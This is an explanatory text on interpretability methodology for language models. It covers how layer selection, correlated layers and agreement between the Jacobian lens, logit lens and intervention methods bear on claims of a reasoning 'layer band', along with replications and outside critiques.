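Choosing a direction's best layer on the test data overstates its accuracy. Suppose a direction classifies examples no better than chance, so its true accuracy is 50% at every layer. With 100 test examples, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the best of 25 independent layers would score about 60% on average. The overstatement is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers give similar results, but a researcher should still choose the layer on one set of examples and test it on another.

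*Selective Steering* chooses its layers on the calibration prompts and tests steering on 104 other prompts, so the choice of layers does not inflate the test results. But it reports each method at its best rotation angle, and picking the best of many angles can exaggerate every method's success.

### Why neighbouring layers agree

A concept written to the residual stream at layer 10 stays there until a later layer removes or overwrites it. Layers 11 to 19 can therefore separate the examples without doing anything with the concept, so positive results at all ten layers are not necessarily ten independent confirmations.

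Errors persist in the same way. If a confound such as prompt length affects the activations at layer 10, its effect can remain for many layers. The researcher also uses the same prompts at every layer, so she doesn't get a new sample each time.

The formula used earlier for correlated token positions also applies to layers. If the results from any two layers have a correlation of 0.9, ten layers carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent layers. If each layer's test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of ten false positives is almost zero when the tests are independent, but still 5% when all ten results are copies of the same one.

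For a better test, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole prompts, keeping each prompt's activations at all layers together, and repeats the entire sweep. She then compares the longest run of positive layers in the real data with the longest runs in the shuffled data. This accounts for the dependence between layers, but not for confounds in the prompts. She can also look at what each layer adds to the residual stream, which shows more directly where the difference between the groups enters it.

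### Readable, changeable and computed

Information can be readable in a band without the model using it there, as in the earlier experiment where "Spanish" appeared in the lens but didn't control the continuation. An intervention can also work at a layer that only passes the information on to a later one. Neither result shows that the model computes the information in that band.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of whether the band persists in models that reuse their layers, describes the original band as the layers where readouts are interpretable and edits have strong effects. However, the band's edges come mainly from the readout statistics. Gurnee and colleagues often edited many layers at once, which doesn't show that the edit works at every layer in the range.

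One experiment found that interventions in different parts of the band have different effects. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. They used 63 such items that the model handled well under both instructions, and removed the concept's lens direction from either early or late layers in the band:

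| Layers changed | When asked to name the concept | When asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Little effect | About five times as likely to say it by mistake |
| 75–92 | Less likely to say it | Less likely to say it |

Removing another concept of the same kind from the early layers had a much smaller effect on mistakes. The model seems to use the early representation of France to avoid outputting "France", and the late one to output it. If the test had only required the model to output the name, the early part of the band would have seemed not to matter.

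A number can rise in the lens rankings before the model has computed it. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers start rising early in the band, before the model could have computed the final answer. This may mean only that the model is predicting some number. The number 21 reaches first place around layer 71, 42 around layer 79, and 49 in the final layers. A lenient ranking threshold would therefore place the last calculation too early.

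Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged lens directions for the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely, so later layers calculate with these values. But replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the lens directions, and the lens shows only its result.

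To show that a band computes 21, a researcher would have to block what those layers add while leaving their inputs intact, and find that 21 no longer appears. She would also need to check that the change hadn't damaged the model's processing in general.

### Why do the early layers look empty?

In early layers, the lens vectors lie in a small part of the activation space. As an extreme example with two coordinates, suppose the averaged Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the unembedding rows for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The lens directions are then (5, 0) for "spider" and (4, 0) for "ant". Both have a second coordinate of zero, so the lens ranks "spider" above "ant" whenever the activation's first coordinate is positive. If the model stores the difference between spiders and ants in the second coordinate, the lens can't show it.

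Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the empty readouts in the first third of the model:

- The lens fails there and misses content that is present. The averaged Jacobian has to relate these layers to a distant final layer, and the model may store content in a form that this map doesn't read.
- The early layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could put into words and that affect its output in a way a linear method could detect. They may still be parsing the text, and abstract content may need more processing to form.

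The lens may have a low effective dimension because averaging cancelled real effects, or because early activations affect the output in only a few consistent ways. The block of similar lens geometry in early layers is also consistent with both explanations, since a faulty lens could have the same fault at every early layer.

The lens can recover some content before layer 38. When a sentence contains a country's name, that name starts to appear in the lens at the same position after only a few layers. But this content is just the input word, so it doesn't show whether the lens would recover an unspoken concept, such as the spider, this early.

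The tuned lens doesn't give a clear answer. In the early layers, its matrix is almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector it adds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that its output there doesn't depend on the input. This could mean that the activations contain little a linear map can use to predict the output. But even the current token gives some information about the next one, so the fitted lens may fail to capture useful information.

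More measurements with the same lens can't distinguish these explanations, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested where the band starts by measuring activations without the lens.

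## When does agreement between methods support a layer band?

Agreement between the Jacobian lens and a second method supports a layer band mainly when the two methods have different weaknesses, because the band is then probably not an artifact of the lens.

### The argument from agreement

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two methods give the same band.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if the band were an artefact.
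3. So the band is probably real.

Agreement between methods supports calling a layer band "real" only if "real" refers to the same claim for each method. Suppose a difference of means separates two groups of prompts in layers 10 to 20, and steering also works there. The separation concerns what the activations contain and the steering result concerns what later layers respond to, so both results could be correct without supporting any common claim about what the model does in those layers.

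The second premise holds only if the methods' errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each method finds the band with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't. One positive result then multiplies the odds that the band is real by 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7, and two independent positive results multiply them by (0.8/0.3)² ≈ 7.1. If the second method always repeats the first method's result, the two together still multiply the odds by only 2.7. The table also covers a case where the second method repeats the first method's result half the time and is otherwise independent.

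| How often the second method copies the first | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the band is real, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 64% |
| Half the time | 3.7 | 48% |
| Always | 2.7 | 40% |

Disagreement between methods is also evidence. If one method finds the band and an independent one doesn't, the odds that the band is real are multiplied by 2.7 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.76, so it is slightly less likely than before either test. A researcher who tries five methods and publishes only the two that agree has therefore left out most of the evidence.

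Two differences of means from the same prompts share every confound in those prompts. A difference of means and an averaged Jacobian share fewer confounds, because one uses labelled examples and the other uses gradients on ordinary text. But very large coordinates can distort both, and both depend on how activations grow with depth.

### How much overlap does chance produce?

Suppose two methods each give a band of eight layers in a model with 25. Each band can start at any of 18 layers, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 combinations. In 142 of them, the bands share at least four layers, so two bands placed at random overlap by at least half about 44% of the time.

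Longer bands overlap by chance even more often. The band from 38 to 92 contains 14 of the 25 sampled layers, and two random 14-layer bands overlap by at least half 86% of the time. Chance overlap is also more common if neither method can select layers near the ends of the model. If both exclude the first three and last three sampled layers, two random 8-layer bands overlap by at least half 61% of the time.

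These baselines move each band as a block because neighbouring layers usually give similar results. If we instead choose eight layers individually at random, the chance of sharing at least four falls from 44% to 19%, and the chance of sharing at least seven falls from 16% to about 0.013%. Shuffling layers one by one therefore makes the overlap between two real bands seem more surprising than it is.

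The same problem affects comparisons of whole curves, such as steering success and classification accuracy at each layer. With 25 independent layers, a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction arises by chance about 1% of the time. If the curves are so smooth that they contain only five independent values, a correlation that strong arises by chance about 39% of the time.

A suitable null comparison has no real agreement between the methods but keeps the dependence between layers. One option is to shift one curve along the layers and recompute the correlation at each position. With 25 layers there are only 25 positions, so the p-value can't be lower than 4%. Values shifted past one end also have to wrap around to the other, which puts values from the first and last layers side by side even though those layers aren't adjacent.

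The earlier test, which shuffles the labels of whole prompts, works better for methods that use labelled prompts. The researcher runs both methods on the same shuffled data, records how much the two bands overlap, and repeats this many times. This estimates the overlap to expect when the labels are unrelated to the prompts, while preserving the dependence between the methods and between the layers.

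The Jacobian lens has no labels to shuffle, so it needs a different control. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the same random rotation to all the lens vectors as a control for a different experiment. This preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but breaks their connection to the activations. A researcher could use the rotated vectors to test band measures that involve activations, such as how peaked the readouts are. But rotation can't change the similarity of lens geometry or the effective dimension, because both depend only on those lengths and angles. A lens fitted to a randomly initialized model would be a better control for those two measures.

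### Mixed inputs

If the six lens measures behind the band were independent and had the probabilities above, they would multiply the odds by about 360. But they all use the same averaged Jacobians, so they could provide as little evidence as a single measure. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change in the activations themselves at the start of the band.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with

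(1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. It varied α from 0, where the input is purely country B, to 1, where it is purely country A, and recorded the activation at the mixed token in every sampled layer.

At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

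share = (h(α) − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. The formula contains no gradients, and the vector h_A − h_B is the difference between two matched activations, so this measurement is closer to a difference of means than to the lens.

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. The lens readouts changed at a similar depth. Before layer 38, the countries appeared in the lens only when the input was fairly unambiguous, but by layer 38, one of them appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

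An average share of 0.5 over many sentences could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries, or that half the activations represent one country and half the other. To tell which, Gurnee and colleagues examined individual trials at the most ambiguous α for each pair. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. By the middle of the band, they clustered near 0 and 1, so in most trials the activation represented a single country.

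This is the best evidence that something in the model changes near the start of the band, but it doesn't place the change exactly at layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the transition width, the change in α needed to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9. The width would be 0.8 if the activation simply followed the mixture and 0 if it switched perfectly. It fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42.

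They measured it separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' lens vectors and for the remainder after removing the 16 strongest lens vectors. The lens part had the narrower transition and reached its minimum earlier. About halfway through the model, the lens part had clearly settled on one country or the other, while the remainder was still near 0.5 in many trials. The start of the band therefore depends on which part of the activation we measure and how complete we require the switch to be.

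The width can also fall in layers after the one that selects the country. Suppose the two input vectors differ by a vector of length 1, which stays in the residual stream. An early layer adds a perpendicular part, also of length 1, that switches completely from B to A at α = 0.5. The share then rises from 0 to 0.25, jumps to 0.75 and rises to 1, which gives a width of 0.6. If later layers enlarge the switching part to length 3, the share jumps from 0.05 to 0.95, and the width is 0. The early layer selects the country in both cases, but the width reflects the sharp switch only once the switching part is much larger than the input difference.

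A sharp switch can develop gradually over several layers, without a special event at any one of them. If every layer multiplied the difference from an even split by 1.3, ten layers would multiply it by almost 14. The experiment also tested only country names, with input vectors that never occur in ordinary use. Its results can't be used to locate the end of the band, because the switch stays about equally sharp in all later layers.

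The paper's comparison between language models and the brain predicts a sudden change of this kind. In the theory that inspired the comparison, information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many brain processes at once, and it enters that workspace through an abrupt amplification called ignition. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In their first draft, they wrote that the paper hadn't fully demonstrated ignition. They proposed showing the model a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image with varying contrast, and checking whether the lens representation switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. They also suggested looking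 for two clusters of responses at the threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues added the mixed-input analysis after that draft. In an update, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that the later layers quickly settle on one interpretation. They had predicted this pattern before seeing the new analysis, which makes the result more convincing than if they had only explained it afterwards. But the experiment tests a choice between two countries. The contrast test that Dehaene and Naccache propose would show whether a single concept enters abruptly as its signal gets stronger.

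### Evidence from the model's weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the band in the model's weights. Each layer contains an MLP, a network that processes every token position separately. They fed lens vectors into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with that for random directions. The ratio was close to 1 before the band, rose to about 10 within it and fell in the final layers. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream, the ratio stayed near 1 in every layer.

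This result depends partly on how the lens is computed. The gradients behind a lens vector pass through the next MLP, so directions that this MLP amplifies can have a larger effect on the output and a larger weight in the lens. A faulty lens might not show such a clear rise, but the method itself produces some relationship between the two measurements.

Another measurement, which doesn't use the lens, takes the directions that individual MLP neurons write and measures how unevenly attention heads in neighbouring layers respond to them. A high value means that a few heads respond strongly and most hardly respond. The values rose moderately above the random baseline near the start of the band and returned to it shortly afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues count this as lens-independent support for the band. The rise is evidence of a change near the start, but it is too brief to show that the following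 layers form one long band, and the measurement doesn't involve unspoken concepts.

### Interventions at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49, with mean-based vectors. To change the first sum from 21 to another value, such as 30, they averaged activations over many prompts with the new sum, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. With a sum of 30, the new answer should be 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. They repeated this at each layer and compared the model's score for the new answer with its score for 49.

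| Value | Reaches first place in the lens | Mean-based change alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | Around layer 79 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Changing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. At earlier layers, the averages probably don't yet contain the first sum, so their difference carries little information about it. At later layers, the model has probably already used the sum.

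The mean-based vectors don't use the averaged Jacobian, so a fault in the lens wouldn't easily produce this match. The last row adds little evidence, because changing the answer just before the output should work in any model. For the other two rows, if the mean-based changes took effect at two random layers of the band, with 21 before 42, both would fall within one sampled layer of the lens result about 9% of the time. The match is encouraging, but one prompt isn't strong evidence.

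The match also depends on counting a number only when it ranks first in the lens. All three numbers start rising in the rankings at much earlier layers, so a more lenient threshold would have made the two methods disagree. A stronger test would fix the threshold in advance and use many calculations.

In the earlier two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the intermediate concept first. Neel Nanda considers another explanation in his commentary in the same collection. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with a "capital city" direction in parallel to get Paris, without first identifying France. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

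If this explanation is right, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well in the same layers. Nanda considers the explanation unlikely for Claude, because swapping the country was much more effective in the relevant layers. But in his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. For those prompts, a successful swap doesn't show that the model reasons in two steps, or that the layers where the swap works are a reasoning band.

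Interventions can also reveal differences within a band. In the earlier experiment about naming or avoiding a country, removing the country's lens direction had different effects in the early and late parts of the band. Even if another method gave the same edges, 38 and 92, that wouldn't make the layers between them a single functional unit. The experiment doesn't test the edges, since both interventions were inside the band. To test the early edge, researchers would have to apply the same intervention before layer 38 and check whether its effect disappears.

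### When vectors agree and readouts don't

Two methods can have similar vectors but produce different readouts. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses at every sampled layer in three ways:

- the average cosine between two lenses' vectors for the same token
- the difference between their readout probabilities
- how often they had the same top token

In layers 0 to 33, the logit and tuned lens vectors had a cosine of about 0.9, yet their readouts almost never had the same top token. The cosine compares only the part of each lens that multiplies the activation, and leaves out the constant that the tuned lens adds. Suppose that, before the constant is added, both lenses give "spider" a score of 2 and a comma a score of 1. If the tuned lens then adds 3 to the comma's score, its top token becomes the comma, while the logit lens's top token is still "spider". When Gurnee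 and colleagues removed the constant, the difference between the readouts almost vanished.

Neither lens gave meaningful readouts in the early layers, so the cosine of 0.9 alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that the two methods had found the same band of concepts there.

Between about layers 38 and 58, the top tokens of the Jacobian and logit lenses rarely matched, even as the cosine between their vectors rose to about 0.7. At that cosine, about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector, which is enough to change the ranking of thousands of tokens. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the two lenses' readouts became steadily more similar.

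In the last few layers, all three lenses agreed in both vectors and readouts. This agreement doesn't independently confirm an output stage, because all three lenses use the same unembedding matrix and few layers remain before it is applied. Nanda also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to effects at the same token position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. So the Jacobian and logit lenses may have much in common in earlier layers too.

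Interventions with two vectors can have similar effects even when the vectors point in different directions. For the two-step questions described earlier, the lens part accounted for 10–15% of the mean-based vector's squared length, a cosine of about 0.32 to 0.39 between that part and the whole vector. Swaps with the lens part still succeeded about as often as swaps with the raw lens vectors. A low cosine between a difference of means and a lens direction is therefore weak evidence against a shared band, especially before whitening. But equal success rates don't show that two vectors represent the same thing, because different changes to an activation can have the same effect on one output.

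Band edges are the most direct comparison, but they depend heavily on the criterion:

| Measurement | Where the change begins | Uses the Jacobian lens? |
|---|---|---|
| Lens statistics | About layer 38 | Yes |
| Mixed inputs, sharp switching in the whole activation | About layer 38 | No |
| Mixed inputs, narrowing of the transition | About layer 21, continuing to 42 | Only to divide the activation |
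| Logit lens, useful intermediate concepts | About layer 62 | No |

The logit lens gives a band of about eight sampled layers, from 62 to 92, which lies entirely inside the Jacobian lens's band of 14. Calling this complete overlap would be misleading, because the two bands start almost a quarter of the model's depth apart. A random 8-layer band would also fall inside the longer one 39% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the logit lens's later start to its failure to correct for changes in coordinates. This is plausible, since the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate concepts in layers where the logit lens didn't. But if a researcher counts the logit lens as confirmation from layer 62 onwards and dismisses it before then, its results can't count against the band.

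The band's late edge has less independent support than its early edge. The mixed-input experiment shows no change near layer 92, and any lens must approach the model's next-token prediction in the final layers.

### Replications and outside criticism

Nanda reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. The arithmetic results particularly impressed him because the values became readable in the predicted order. But he isn't convinced of all the structural details, which include the layer band. He suspects that some of the evidence for them has other explanations or won't generalize to other models. His replication therefore supports using the lens to find intermediate concepts more than it supports the exact layers where the band starts and ends.

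*JLence*, the small independent reproduction, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and in Gemma-2 9B, the match rate was near zero in early layers, rose slowly in the middle layers and then steeply to 100% at the end. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma's 42, the rate was 11–14% for the Jacobian lens and 6–8% for the logit lens. In the middle layers of the smallest Qwen model, the logit lens matched at least as often as the Jacobian lens.

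This reproduces the general shape of the curve in two other model families. But it is weak evidence for the band, because it repeats one of the original lens measures and the curve must rise to 100% at the end. In Gemma, *JLence* singles out the middle layers from about 45% to 62% of the depth, a much narrower range than the original 38% to 92%. For interventions on the same model, it used layers 14 to 29, or about 33% to 69%. It scaled this range from the one used for smaller models, so the range isn't a separate estimate of where the band lies.

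*JLence* reproduced the swap between France and China. In Gemma-2 9B, exchanging the two lens directions in the middle layers changed the model's answer for France's capital from Paris to Beijing and for its language from French to Mandarin. The same swap also changed the answer for Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing, which should not happen if the direction is specific to France. The Germany control worked in the 7B Qwen model and failed in the 1.5B one, so specificity didn't improve steadily with size across the three models.

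The most important disagreement concerns what the band does. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the strongest lens directions in Claude damaged multi-step reasoning but left many simpler tasks intact. *JLence* removed 40 lens-based directions from layers 15 to 32 of Gemma-2 9B and compared the result with removing an equal number of random directions:

| Directions removed | Change in multi-step reasoning | Change in automatic tasks |
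|---|---|---|
| Lens-based | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| Random | −31.8% | −42.9% |

The lens-based directions were hardly more important for reasoning than random ones. Swapping the Spanish and French directions also did not reproduce the selective effect in Claude. The model changed its answer about the language of a passage, as expected, but it also began to continue the Spanish passage in French.

*JLence* attributes these failures to model size and to differences in how the two projects identify active lens directions. Sampling noise is another possibility. To save memory, the *JLence* instructions for the removal test on Gemma-2 9B call for estimating the Jacobian from eight 16-token fragments, or 128 tokens in total. The original lens used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. *JLence* also removed the same 40 directions on every prompt in this test, while Gurnee and colleagues chose the strongest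 ten at each position. Fixed directions alone can't explain the negative results, because a separate *JLence* test on the Qwen models chose directions for each input and didn't find the selective effect either. But these results don't show whether a well-estimated lens would also fail on models of this size.

Even if every method agreed on the band's edges, the band might not be a global workspace. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that the traditional theory describes separate modules that all receive the workspace's contents. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have no evidence of such modules in Claude. A language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, only some of which the lens directions affect. Agreement between methods would support a claim about where unspoken concepts become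 readable, but it wouldn't settle whether those layers coordinate the rest of the model as the theory requires.
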